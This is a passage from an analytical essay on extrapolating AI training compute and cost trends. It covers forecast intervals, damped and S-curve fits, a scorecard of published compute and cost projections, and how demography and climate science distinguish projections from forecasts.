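The first τ in the last bracket comes from new shocks, which accumulate year by year. The term τ² ÷ m comes from error in the estimated growth rate, which carries into every year of the forecast. A longer record shrinks the second term but not the first. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the record. The factor (m − 1) ÷ (m − 3) is there because K is also an estimate. The forecast then follows a Student t distribution, a bell curve with thicker tails than the normal one.

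An invented compute record shows how this works. Suppose the largest training runs from 2019 to 2025 had these sizes in powers of ten: 22.5, 22.8, 23.9, 24.4, 25.3, 25.9 and 26.7. The six yearly changes average 0.7, which is growth of 5× a year, and K is 0.29. For a 90% interval with six changes, the t distribution gives a multiplier of 2.015, so the margin two years ahead is:

2.015 × 0.29 × √(2 + 4 ÷ 6) ≈ 0.95

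That is 0.95 powers of ten, or a factor of 9 in each direction.

| Year | Central forecast (FLOP) | 90% interval (FLOP) | Margin, independent shocks | Margin, correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 6 × 10²⁶ to 1.1 × 10²⁸ | 4× | 4× |
| 2027 | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 1.4 × 10²⁷ to 1.1 × 10²⁹ | 9× | 14× |
| 2030 | 1.6 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10²⁸ to 9 × 10³¹ | 59× | 190× |

The central forecast is the ordinary straight-line projection. The distribution around it adds probabilities that a projection leaves out, such as a 58% chance that the largest run in 2027 exceeds 10²⁸ FLOP. It also allows for growth stopping, with just under a 2% chance that the largest run in 2027 is smaller than the largest in 2025.

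The last column is there because the simple formula was too optimistic. Errors grew with the horizon as Farmer and Lafond had predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implied, apparently because good and bad years tend to come in runs. They added a parameter for this, θ, and found that a value of 0.63 matched the errors well. The table uses their corrected formula, which is only approximate for so short a record. If the shocks were independent, a record of sixteen changes instead of six would reduce the margin for 2030 from 59× to 20×.

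These tests are good evidence that a trend can be a usable forecast, and Way and colleagues rely on them when they call the approach reliable. Adding more information hasn't helped much so far. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared time trends with forecasts based on cumulative production, and in the vast majority of cases both missed in the same direction by a similar amount.

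This evidence applies less well to AI training than to solar panels. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that showed no significant improvement over their full record, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. Someone forecasting the cost of nuclear power decades ago would not have known to leave it out. The tests therefore show how accurate trend forecasts were for technologies that did keep improving.

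Farmer and Lafond's forecasts were also of unit costs, such as the cost of a watt of solar capacity. Price-performance is a similar quantity, but training compute is closer to production, the amount people buy. They suspected that production strays from exponential growth more systematically than cost does. Training compute also grows 5× a year, faster than any technology in their data improved. The fastest was DNA sequencing, where costs fell by about 57% a year, or 2.3× more sequencing per dollar each year. Faster trends in their data were also noisier.

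### Damped trends

Forecasting competitions provide another test, because they compare methods on data that was not used to fit them. In 1982 Makridakis and colleagues published the first M-competition, which used 1,001 series of business, economic and population data. Methods that extended a linear trend typically overshot at long horizons.

Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, tried a simple correction on the same series. Their forecast for h steps ahead is:

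current level + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) × current trend

When φ is 1, the trend continues in full. When φ is below 1, each further step adds less than the one before and the forecast levels off. The software sets φ to the value that would have worked best on the past data.

The damped forecasts had an average error of 16.2%, compared with 18.1% for the linear ones. The errors were 8.3% and 8.7% at one step ahead, and 21.7% and 24.8% at eighteen steps. The typical series improved less, with the median error falling from 8.8% to 8.4%, and the linear trend did slightly better at a few of the shorter horizons. According to a later paper, *Why the damped trend works*, choosing a separate method for each series has not yet produced more accurate forecasts than damping every series.

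These results don't settle whether to taper a projection of training compute, as Scharre does, or extend it in a straight line, because damping helped most where trends were erratic and training compute is a yearly series with a strong trend. In a smaller sample of 111 series, the method damped more than 70% of the quarterly and monthly ones. It damped only about 20% of the yearly series, most of which had a strong trend, and its forecasts for them were about as good as the linear ones. A rival system that damped every series produced forecasts well below the data when the trend was strong.

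The competition results are a reason for caution about forecasting exponential growth, because even linear trends overshot. A straight line on a logarithmic chart projects much faster growth than a linear trend. Gardner and McKenzie's formula would produce exponential growth if φ were above 1, which they called "probably a dangerous option" for automatic forecasting.

Even light damping substantially lowers a forecast over several years. A φ of 0.9, applied to the logarithm of training compute, gives growth of about 380× over five years, compared with 3,100× without damping.

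### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

Some forecasters try to do better by fitting an S-shaped curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off. The best-known version is the logistic curve, which results when the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached, as in the earlier example with a spending limit. If y is the growing quantity, k its early growth rate and L the ceiling, the curve is:

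y = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

The date t₀ is the inflection point, when y reaches half of L. Long before that date, the curve is almost the same as the exponential L × e^(k(t − t₀)). Dividing one by the other gives:

logistic ÷ exponential = 1 − y ÷ L

A logistic curve's shortfall from its early exponential trend equals the fraction of the ceiling it has reached. At 1% of the ceiling the curve is 1% below the exponential, and at 10% it is 10% below. Compute estimates can easily be off by a factor of 2, which is as large as the gap when the curve is halfway to the ceiling.

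The table follows a quantity that starts out growing 5× a year.

| Share of ceiling reached | Shortfall from the exponential | Current growth rate | Time since 10% of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4.9× a year | −1.5 years |
| 10% | 10% | 4.3× a year | 0 |
| 25% | 25% | 3.3× a year | 0.7 years |
| 50% | 50% | 2.2× a year | 1.4 years |
| 90% | 90% | 1.2× a year | 2.7 years |

Growth slows from nearly its normal rate to almost zero in less than three years. Only a handful of frontier models come out in that time, and outsiders may not learn their training compute until later.

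*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that early data can provide a lot of information about the growth rate but very little about whatever will eventually slow it. In one of its examples, growth is exactly exponential until the quantity reaches half its ceiling, and only then begins to slow. Before that point, even unlimited, error-free data would fit every possible ceiling equally well.

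Fitting a logistic curve to a trend produces a ceiling mostly because the forecaster assumed that shape. Such fits tend to put the inflection point close to the present. Sandberg and colleagues cite decades of predictions that world oil production was about to peak, and a July 2020 paper that predicted 14 million COVID-19 infections worldwide in total. When they wrote a year later, the count was at least ten times that. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) found that standard methods can put the ceiling too low even after 30% of the curve is visible. Wagenvoort's own method, based on 120 past technologies, gives a median forecast for solar of 80,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2050, with a 90% interval from 13,000 to 470,000.

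There is a similar dispute about AI. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, refitted METR's time-horizon data for 15 leading models with an S-curve and found an inflection point in June 2025. Their curve fitted the data more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. They acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because their method minimised errors in hours or minutes while METR's minimised errors on a logarithmic scale. They also write that the data alone can't rule out either curve.

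They also suggest that an exponential trend could come from a succession of technologies. They model capability as the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for the reasoning skills that developers added from late 2024. When one technology levels off, a new one can take over, and the combined curve keeps rising steeply until the last one levels off. Extending the trend therefore assumes that further breakthroughs will arrive in time to keep the curve rising.

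So far there is little sign of a plateau. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024, more than twice the 6 points a year for models without reasoning. But this steady rise, like the earlier data, can't show where the ceiling is. Evidence about a ceiling has to come from elsewhere, such as the supply of chips or a planned change in the law.

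### How far to trust the lines for compute and cost

Extending a trend gives a good forecast when the forecast period is short compared with the past data, the causes of growth are stable, and growth is not close to a known limit. Solar power met these conditions for years while the IEA forecast flat growth. It stopped meeting them when China changed its rules.

The data on frontier language models begin in 2020, so a forecast for 2027 or 2028 extends the trend over a much shorter period than the data cover. A forecast for 2030 extends it over almost as long a period, and by then an error in the estimated growth rate adds nearly as much to the forecast error as new shocks do. Training runs will also probably stop getting longer in about 2027, which would remove one cause of growth.

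Construction plans provide a check on the next two years that doesn't rely on the trend. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If Meta then used all of Hyperion for a nine-month training run at 40% of peak speed, the run would total about 3.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP by autumn 2028, which is growth of 3.7× a year from Grok 4. Growth of 5× a year would mean 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP by then, which would require several linked sites or a larger one. Growth close to 4× a year until 2028 therefore has good support, and 5× has somewhat less.

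Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, so construction need not have started yet on most of the sites that will matter in 2030. A forecast for 2030 therefore has to rely more on the trend, which runs into known limits. In the invented record above, the random walk gives an 82% chance that the largest run in 2030 exceeds 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the size that would likely be feasible by then according to Epoch AI's 2024 study. The formula doesn't account for limits on power or chips, so a forecaster who believes that study should lower the 82% substantially. Epoch AI's statement about 2030 is based mainly on what could be built, and it would be much easier to judge if it included a probability and the minimum growth rate that would count as the trend continuing.

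Training cost is harder to forecast than compute because its past growth rate is still in dispute. Over two years, growth of 2.4× and 3.5× a year leads to totals that differ by only about a factor of two, so either rate is adequate for a rough budget. Over longer periods, the choice of rate matters much more. Cost also depends on how much investors are willing to spend, which can change faster than power capacity.

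Price-performance is the best candidate for extrapolation. Farmer and Lafond tested this kind of quantity, and its growth rate of 1.49× a year is well within the range of their data. But that rate comes from a short and uneven record, so a forecaster would do better to use a longer record, even if its growth rate is less up to date.

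## How published compute and cost projections compare with what happened

Several projections of AI training compute and cost can now be checked against what happened, but judging them takes more than comparing the figures. In 2018, Carey calculated that a single training run would cost $20 billion within about four years if training compute kept doubling every three and a half months. The most expensive known run of 2022, GPT-4's, cost around $40 million, so the figure was 500 times too high. But Carey had used it to argue that growth would have to slow, which it did, and not to predict a $20 billion run.

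### How to score a conditional claim

A projected number can be tested against what happened only if the projection's condition held, such as "compute keeps doubling every 3.4 months". Any claim the author made about whether the condition would hold is separate, and can be tested either way.

If growth did continue, the number can still be wrong, because the researcher may have misjudged the starting value or the past growth rate. The error splits into three factors:

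projected ÷ actual = (X₀ used ÷ true X₀) × (g used ÷ true past g)ᵀ × (true past g ÷ later g)ᵀ

Three factors separate a projected value from the actual one: the error in the starting value, X₀; the error in measuring past growth, g, carried over T years; and any change in the growth trend after publication. Someone who offers only a projection is responsible for the first two, while a forecaster is also responsible for the third.

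No growth rate stays exactly constant, so anyone checking whether a projection's assumed rate held needs a tolerance, ideally one the author supplied. Scharre, for example, gives a range of 7.3 to 13.5 months for the doubling time of training cost. Cost doubled about every 9.9 months between GPT-4 in 2022 and Grok 4 in 2025, so Scharre's assumption held over that period.

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Lower is better. The RAND forecast of an 81% chance of a US training run of 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027 will score 0.04 if the run happens and 0.66 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Most of the projections below don't include a probability, so they can't be scored this way.

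### The record

The table compares six projections with Epoch AI's estimates of what happened. One projection, made by the researcher Ajeya Cotra in 2020, is taken from Scharre's summary of it. In Epoch AI's cost table, the most expensive model of 2024 is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at $50 million, and the most expensive of 2025 is Grok 4 at $500 million. Epoch AI's table lists no models from 2026.

| Projection | Condition | Did it hold? | Projected value | Best estimate in late 2026 |
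|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Compute doubles every 3.4 months | No | 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Carey, 2018 | Compute doubles every 3.5 months | No | $20 billion by about 2022 | $40 million |
| Cotra, 2020 | None for 2025 | Does not apply | $300 million to $1 billion by 2025 | $500 million |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | Compute doubles every 3.4 months | No, as they expected | More than US GDP by mid-2026 | $500 million (largest known, from 2025) |
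| Scharre, 2024 | Cost doubles every 9.7 months | Roughly, from 2022 to 2025 | $280 million in 2024 | $50 million |
| | | | $650 million in 2025 | $500 million |
| | | Unknown | $1.5 billion in 2026 | None |
| Cottier and colleagues, 2024 | Cost grows 2.4× a year | Yes, up to 2025 | Over $1 billion by 2027 | Not yet due |

The 2025 figure in the table is about a thousand times too high. It comes from extending the trend line as Lohn and Musser drew it; OpenAI did not publish a figure for that year.

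Greg Brockman's forecast of five more years of growth, which Carey quotes, was the least accurate of the forecasts of how long the growth would last. At a doubling every 3.5 months, the largest run would have grown more than 100,000-fold by mid-2023, but GPT-4, the largest known model by then, had used about 130 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero. Carey was right that the growth could not last, and Lohn and Musser were right to expect a break "well before 2026". These were fairly safe claims, because continued growth would have led to a training run that cost more than a country could pay.

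OpenAI warned against being confident that the trend would soon end, but this warning is nearly impossible to score because it included no date or probability. Growth stopping soon afterwards doesn't refute the warning, because confidence that it would stop could still have been unjustified.

### How the 2018 trend broke

Alex Lyzhov declared the trend over in a forum note, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021). Lyzhov added newer models to OpenAI's chart and found that the size of the largest training run had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021. It had doubled about ten times in the previous three years, and doubling every 3.4 months would have added another ten or eleven. Returning to the trend line would have required a run about 100 times the size of GPT-3, which Lyzhov estimated would cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion.

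Less than a year later, Lohn and Musser wrote that the same doubling time had continued "more or less uninterrupted from AlexNet to GPT-3". Yet they also put GPT-3 at about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days, when the trend line stood at 20,000 on the day of its release. (A petaFLOPS-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.)

Both readings are understandable, because Lyzhov compared each record with the previous record, while Lohn and Musser compared GPT-3 with a fitted line. AlphaGo Zero used 1,860 petaFLOPS-days in 2017, by Carey's figure, and GPT-3 used just under twice as much two and a half years later, which is a stall. But AlphaGo Zero was far above Lohn and Musser's line. Traced back to October 2017 at a rate of doubling every 3.4 months, the line stood at about 34 petaFLOPS-days. It reached AlphaGo Zero's level in mid-2019, so the largest runs could stop growing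 for more than a year and a half without dropping below it. By the time of GPT-3, the line was at 5.5 times GPT-3's compute, which put GPT-3 about eight months behind the trend.

Such a gap is easy to overlook on a logarithmic chart. Compute grew 600,000-fold from AlexNet to GPT-3, almost six powers of ten, and a 5.5-fold shortfall takes up only about an eighth of that height. The slowdown is easier to see when the growth is divided into periods. OpenAI counted a 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, so compute doubled about 18 times in the first five years and only once in the next two and a half, to GPT-3.

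Lohn and Musser noted the shortfall later in their paper. Nvidia researchers had estimated that training a trillion-parameter model would take 42,000 petaFLOPS-days. Such a model would have been a year behind the trend line if released in October 2021. OpenAI was slower to see a change. In a 2019 addendum, it said it was very uncertain but still saw "many reasons that the trend could continue". By Lyzhov's figures, nobody had clearly exceeded AlphaGo Zero's training compute in the two years before that.

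The evidence for a stall also depended on uncertain estimates for single models. A reader of Lyzhov's note pointed to an earlier estimate of 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that played the video game StarCraft II, which would have kept the trend roughly on track. Lyzhov's figure was 2 × 10²³. The higher estimate assumed that 600 versions of the system had each trained for 14 days. Lyzhov took DeepMind to mean that the versions had joined the training one after another, and used a later paper that described 12 agents training for 44 days. Another reader then found that Lyzhov had confused chips with boards, and correcting this lowered his figure to 6 × 10²². Epoch AI now lists AlphaStar at 1.1 × 10²³, so AlphaStar is not evidence against the stall.

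The compute figure for AlphaGo Zero is a larger source of doubt, because Epoch AI's current figure is hundreds of times lower than OpenAI's. If AlphaGo Zero did not hold the record, the comparison would start from GNMT, a 2016 Google translation model, and compute would have doubled about every eight months from GNMT to GPT-3. Growth on those figures looks slow rather than stalled, but the 3.4-month doubling did not continue from either starting point.

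The cause of the slowdown was unclear in 2021. One reader of the note relayed the writer Gwern's suggestion that supply and demand disruptions were partly to blame and that the slowdown might be temporary. Another asked what a larger model would be for, when somebody had to earn back the cost of GPT-3 first. OpenAI was already training its next large model by the following year.

### Growth after the break

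Lohn and Musser also concluded from the end of the 3.4-month doubling that progress would come less from larger training runs and more from better algorithms and models built for particular uses. They expected growth in compute to "slow rather than end abruptly", but advised policymakers to prioritize talented researchers over outspending rivals on computing power, partly because they thought scale would matter less.

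Training compute has kept growing very fast, but more slowly than OpenAI's earlier estimate of 11.5× a year. According to Epoch AI, the compute trend among the top five language models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020, or 5× a year. On a logarithmic chart, this line is about a third less steep than OpenAI's.

GPT-4 is a good test of Lohn and Musser's expectations. They thought it was late because OpenAI had turned to selling products based on GPT-3, such as the programming tool Codex. They also doubted that developers could coordinate many more chips in one training run, and called this difficulty "arguably the main impediment" to larger models. The biggest system they described had 4,480 chips. OpenAI trained GPT-4 later that year on about 25,000, according to leaked information that Scharre cites.

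They had also estimated that GPT-4 would need at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days, assuming it would have 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3. It actually used about 240,000. The estimate was good partly by luck because, according to leaked information, GPT-4 has only a tenth of the parameters they assumed.

Lohn and Musser calculated that training a model with 100 trillion parameters would take 83,000 chips a year and cost more than $2 billion, which they considered affordable for a nation-state. The run would have taken about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Three and a half years after their paper, xAI, a private company, released Grok 4, which took slightly more compute to train. Epoch AI estimates that the training cost $500 million. At the cloud prices that Lohn and Musser used, the same compute would have cost about $2.6 billion.

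They had ruled out only the fast growth rate on the grounds of cost. In the same year, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated how long compute could keep doubling every six months, the slower rate that Sevilla and colleagues had measured. Scharre reports their estimate as another 8 to 18 years, depending on how fast hardware improved. In the four years since, compute has grown slightly faster than that rate.

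OpenAI turned away from larger final training runs for a time in 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that each earlier GPT model had been roughly 100 times larger than the one before, a pattern that would have required 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 instead used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI had judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. OpenAI then relied more on post-training, the stage that follows the initial training on text, and market pressure left it little time to scale that up.

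Grok 4 set a new record for training compute a month before GPT-5 was released, although OpenAI's main models alone would have suggested that the trend had broken. OpenAI was not cutting back on compute either. Epoch AI puts the company's spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, and thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That spending covers far more than single training runs, but the increase is hard to reconcile with a turn away from scale.

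Algorithms also improved quickly. Lohn and Musser were right to expect a large contribution from them, but it supplemented larger training runs instead of replacing them.

### Cost projections from 2020 to 2024

Cotra's range of $300 million to $1 billion for 2025 has held up best. GPT-3 had just cost about $2 million, so the range implied a 150- to 500-fold increase in five years, and Grok 4's cost fell near the middle of it. Cotra estimated what developers would be willing to pay, with spending growth slowing over time, while every other figure in the table came from extending a constant rate. From 2025 to 2040, Cotra's figures imply that cost doubles only about every two years. It's too early to judge that part of the projection, though recent growth has been far faster.

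Lucky timing made the projections look more accurate. At the end of 2024, the most expensive known model had cost $50 million, so Cotra's range would have looked much too high. Scharre's central projection for 2024 was too high by a factor of more than five, and even the low end of its 95% band, $170 million, was too high. A year later, the central projection was too high by a factor of only 1.3.

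The compute used in the largest training runs rises in jumps, so a smooth line will be too high in some years and too low in others. Scharre's compute line passed 10²⁶ FLOP by early 2024 at the latest, but the first model above that level in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, in February 2025. Grok 4 reached 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP five months later. The shortfall in 2024 may be smaller than it looks, because Epoch AI's cost table has no 2024 model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

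The comparison also depends on whether a model is dated by its training or its release. Scharre placed GPT-4 in 2022, when OpenAI trained it. If the line starts from the model's release in March 2023 instead, it reaches about $365 million in July 2025, and Grok 4 is above it. Epoch AI accounted for a similar delay when it compared the research spending of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, with the cost of their final training runs. Developers pay for computing months before a model comes out, so Epoch matched each period's spending to models released one quarter later.

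The next table splits the error of three projections into the factors from the formula above. The first row uses fits by Sevilla and colleagues to their own, larger set of models. The second starts from GPT-4's cost of $40 million and doubles it every 18 months, a rate that Ben Cottier published in 2023.

| Projection | Total error | Starting value | Past rate | Later change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
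| Compute doubling every 3.4 months, December 2017 to February 2022 | 12× too high | Not compared | 2.3× too high | 5.3× too high |
| Cost doubling every 18 months, March 2023 to July 2025 | 4.3× too low | None | 2.6× too low | 1.6× too low |
| Scharre's cost line, 2022 to 2025 | 1.3× too high | 1.25× too high | 1.06× too low | 1.11× too high |

OpenAI had measured past growth fairly well. For the same years, Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.7 months (interval 2.8 to 6.2). For later years, they found 4.5 months across all models (interval 3.3 to 7.1). Those intervals overlap so much that the slowdown could be noise. Among the largest models alone, however, the doubling time rose from 3.0 months to 8.7, a much clearer slowdown. OpenAI's projection was about the largest models, so its main error was assuming that past growth would continue at the same rate.

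The error in Cottier's 2023 growth rate came mostly from measurement. A year later, Cottier and colleagues used a different set of models and found growth of 2.4× a year, compared with the 1.6× that an 18-month doubling implies. Scharre's small error for 2025 comes almost entirely from the starting value, because Epoch AI has since lowered its estimate for GPT-4 from $50 million to $40 million. A 2023 projection by Lennart Heim, which Scharre describes, started much further off. It used $9 million for Google's PaLM, which Epoch AI now puts at $3 million, though part of that gap may come from different definitions of cost.

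Grok 4's estimated cost can't show whether cost growth had begun to taper by 2025, because it falls between the two projections for that year. Scharre's tapered projection gives about $410 million and the straight-line projection gives $650 million. The projections are further apart for 2026, at about $720 million and $1.5 billion, but there is no cost estimate for a 2026 model to compare them with.

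Developers had the hardware for a larger run. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, enough for about a million H100 chips. If 200,000 of them ran for 90 days at 40% of peak speed, they would perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or twice as many with a simpler 8-bit number format. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, adjusted for a year of improvement in price-performance, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would cost about $670 million, close to the taper. A run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, five times the size of Grok 4, would cost about $1.7 billion, close to the straight line.

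The same missing data make it hard to check the claim by Cottier and colleagues that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. If costs grow 3.5× a year from Grok 4's level, they pass $1 billion in January 2026. If they grow 2.4× a year, they pass it in April 2026. If the trend has held, a developer has probably already paid that much for a single run, but outsiders can confirm it only if somebody discloses enough about the model.

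## How demography, climate science and public budgeting separate projections from forecasts

Lohn and Musser extended a trend to show that it could not continue, so anyone who calls their line a failed prediction has misread it. Demographers, climate scientists and budget analysts have dealt with the same kind of misreading for decades. All three fields have official definitions of a projection, but many users ignore them.

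### Demography

Early demographers called all their figures for future population "estimates". In the mid-1940s the birth rate in the United States and other countries unexpectedly rose, and the official figures turned out badly wrong. Keyfitz (1984), in *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting*, writes that the agencies couldn't stop publishing because demand was strong, but they feared that people would start to distrust the census as well. So they began to call the figures projections, meaning that they had worked out the consequences of some assumptions and made no claim about the future.

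Readers continued to use projections as forecasts, as Nathan Keyfitz had pointed out in 1972. Most never looked at the assumptions, and they reasoned that a census office was unlikely to choose ones it thought unreasonable. By 1984 Keyfitz was calling the label "projection" a useful fiction, because it protected the agency while still giving the public a forecast.

Agencies differed in how they described their projections. In 1982 the US Census Bureau listed its assumptions, such as net immigration of 450,000 people a year, but did not mention that anyone might use the results as forecasts. By then the United Nations had largely stopped treating its projections as purely conditional and described its medium variant as the more likely course. Keyfitz noticed that the bureau's figure of 450,000 made no allowance for illegal immigration. He presumed that the bureau did not want to accuse the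 Department of Justice of tolerating lawbreaking, and he thought the assumption helped to calm Congress, even though the bureau had not presented it as a prediction.

Keyfitz (1982), in *Can Knowledge Improve Forecasts?*, further complained that agencies stated their assumptions vaguely or not at all, and never published enough data for anyone to repeat the arithmetic. He also objected that they gave high and low variants without a probability, so a reader couldn't tell whether the range had a 50% or a 99.9% chance of containing the outcome.

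In the high variant of the United Nations' population projections, women in every country have on average half a child more than in the medium variant, and in the low variant half a child fewer. That range may be sensible for one country, but the world total would reach the high variant only if the medium variant underestimated fertility in almost every country at once. Suppose 25 countries of equal size each have a margin of error of 10%, and their errors are independent. The margin for their total is then 10% ÷ √25, or 2%, while adding up the 25 high figures gives a total 10% above the central one. Real errors are partly shared between countries, so the right margin for the total is between 2% and 10%.

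Since the mid-2010s the United Nations has published probabilistic projections alongside the variants. Its statisticians fit a model to each country's past fertility and life expectancy, also using data from other countries. They then simulate thousands of possible paths and calculate the population along each one. The probability of an event is the share of paths in which it happens. In 2024 this method gave an 80% chance that world population would peak before 2100. The figure still depends on the model, especially the assumption that future changes in fertility will resemble past ones, but later censuses can show whether the intervals were too narrow. The change was slow. *Introduction* (Lutz and Goldstein, 2004) opened a collection on such methods about a decade before the UN began publishing these projections, and the collection included a paper on developing the methods at the Census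 Bureau.

A projection can be useful even when it is wrong. Keyfitz gives the example of a telephone company that plans its handsets, exchanges and lines around one population figure. If the figure is wrong, the company still has the right number of handsets for its exchanges. But planners can also treat a projected number as a need they must meet. The 1975 edition of the government's *Statistical Abstract* reported that Americans used 8,902 kilowatt-hours of electricity each in 1973, up from 4,229 in 1960, and forecast 22,442 for 1990. The forecast implied growth of 5.6% a year, close to the past rate of 5.9%, so it was nearly a straight-line projection. Keyfitz thought that a number in such a prestigious publication was a strong argument for expanding the power companies. Actual use in 1990 was a little over half the forecast.

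### Climate science

The glossary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines a projection as a potential future course of some quantity, often calculated with a model. A projection depends on assumptions that may or may not come true. The glossary defines a climate prediction as an attempt to estimate what the climate will actually do, for example over the next season or decade.

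Climate scientists don't always follow this usage. *"Prediction" or "Projection"?* (Bray, 2013) reports a survey by Dennis Bray and Hans von Storch in which about 29% of respondents associated probable developments with projections and about 20% associated possible developments with predictions, both contrary to the guidelines. The answers probably come from the pair's 2008 survey, which about 370 scientists completed, fewer than a fifth of those invited. The low response rate makes these percentages rough, but they suggest that a reader can't tell what a climate scientist means from the word alone.

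Climate projections include probabilities, but these are conditional on emissions following a given scenario. For the new "medium" emissions scenario, *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) gives a central estimate of 2.8°C of warming by 2100, a 5% to 95% range of 2.1°C to 3.7°C, and about a 2% chance of 4°C or more. In the notation used earlier for compute, climate scientists publish P(X given path) but not P(path), the probability of the scenario itself.

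Climate researchers have disagreed since 2001 about whether to assign probabilities to emissions scenarios. The IPCC had just published 40 scenarios, produced with six models, without giving any of them a probability. Schneider (2001), in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, argued that combating warming requires first assessing how likely it is, and that without expert probabilities, policymakers would have to make up their own. Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), who had both worked on the IPCC scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and "not try to guess which is likeliest to occur". They argued that probabilities in natural science come from repeated measurements, and that nobody can measure how often societies choose one energy system over another.

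#### RCP8.5 as "business as usual"

In 2011 researchers published the next set of scenarios, four pathways for climate modellers to use, named after the extra heating they produce by 2100 in watts per square metre. The highest, RCP8.5, assumed no climate policy and a fivefold increase in coal use. Hausfather and colleagues put it at about the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios then available. That rank is not a probability, because modellers don't publish scenarios in proportion to how likely they are.

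Many papers nevertheless called RCP8.5 "business as usual", as if it were the expected result of doing nothing. Detlef van Vuuren, who has led much of the work on these scenarios, said in *Factcheck* (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026) that it was a "low-probability, high-risk scenario" from the start. Hausfather and colleagues blame the confusion partly on poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them.

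In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome, because clean energy had become much cheaper and coal use had levelled off. *Scientific American* reported that one of their concerns was that unreasonable scenarios could make climate targets look harder to reach than they are.

The replies disputed different points. *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), by the climate scientist Michael Mann, objected to the message and contrasted the 3°C of warming that Hausfather expected with the 3°C to 5°C usually cited from the IPCC. Gavin Schmidt's *BAU wow wow* (2020) did not object to dropping the phrase "business as usual" but found the change "just not very substantive". Later that year, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*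 (2020), which defended the scenario itself. It reported that total past emissions were within 1% of the scenario's and that RCP8.5 was the best match until mid-century under current and stated policies.

That close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because a cumulative total responds slowly when growth changes. Suppose emissions grow 2% a year for ten years and then stay flat for five, while a scenario assumes 2% growth throughout. In the last year actual emissions are 9% below the scenario, but the fifteen-year total is only 2% below. Annual emissions are therefore a better guide to whether a trend has changed. Over the past decade they have stayed closer to RCP4.5, according to McSweeney and colleagues.

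The scientists who design the shared climate scenarios have dropped the highest one, the successor to RCP8.5. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, call its emissions "implausible", given cheaper renewables, new climate policy and recent emissions. They still decline to give their seven new scenarios probabilities, because the necessary judgements "are not widely shared across the community". But they do judge likelihood without numbers, since they define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood and expect their highest and lowest scenarios to be less likely than the ones in between. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* used a set of probabilistic emissions projections and found a chance well below 1% that emissions in 2100 would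 exceed those in RCP8.5's successor.

Politicians have misread the scenario too. A White House order of May 2025, printed in the Federal Register (2025), correctly stated that "presenting RCP 8.5 as a likely outcome is misleading". A year later, when the new scenarios came out, President Trump announced that the United Nations had admitted its RCP8.5 projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!". He was treating the scenario as a prediction, which the order had called misleading. The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, had neither written the scenario nor retired it.

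Misreading a baseline also distorts measures of progress. The new medium scenario has 1.7°C less warming than RCP8.5, and someone who took RCP8.5 as a forecast will credit policy and technology with the whole difference. Hausfather and colleagues instead compare the medium scenario with the average no-policy scenario, which has about 3.5°C of warming, and credit policy and technology with around 0.7°C. They add that nobody can know the true figure, because nobody can observe the world without those policies.

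### Public budgets

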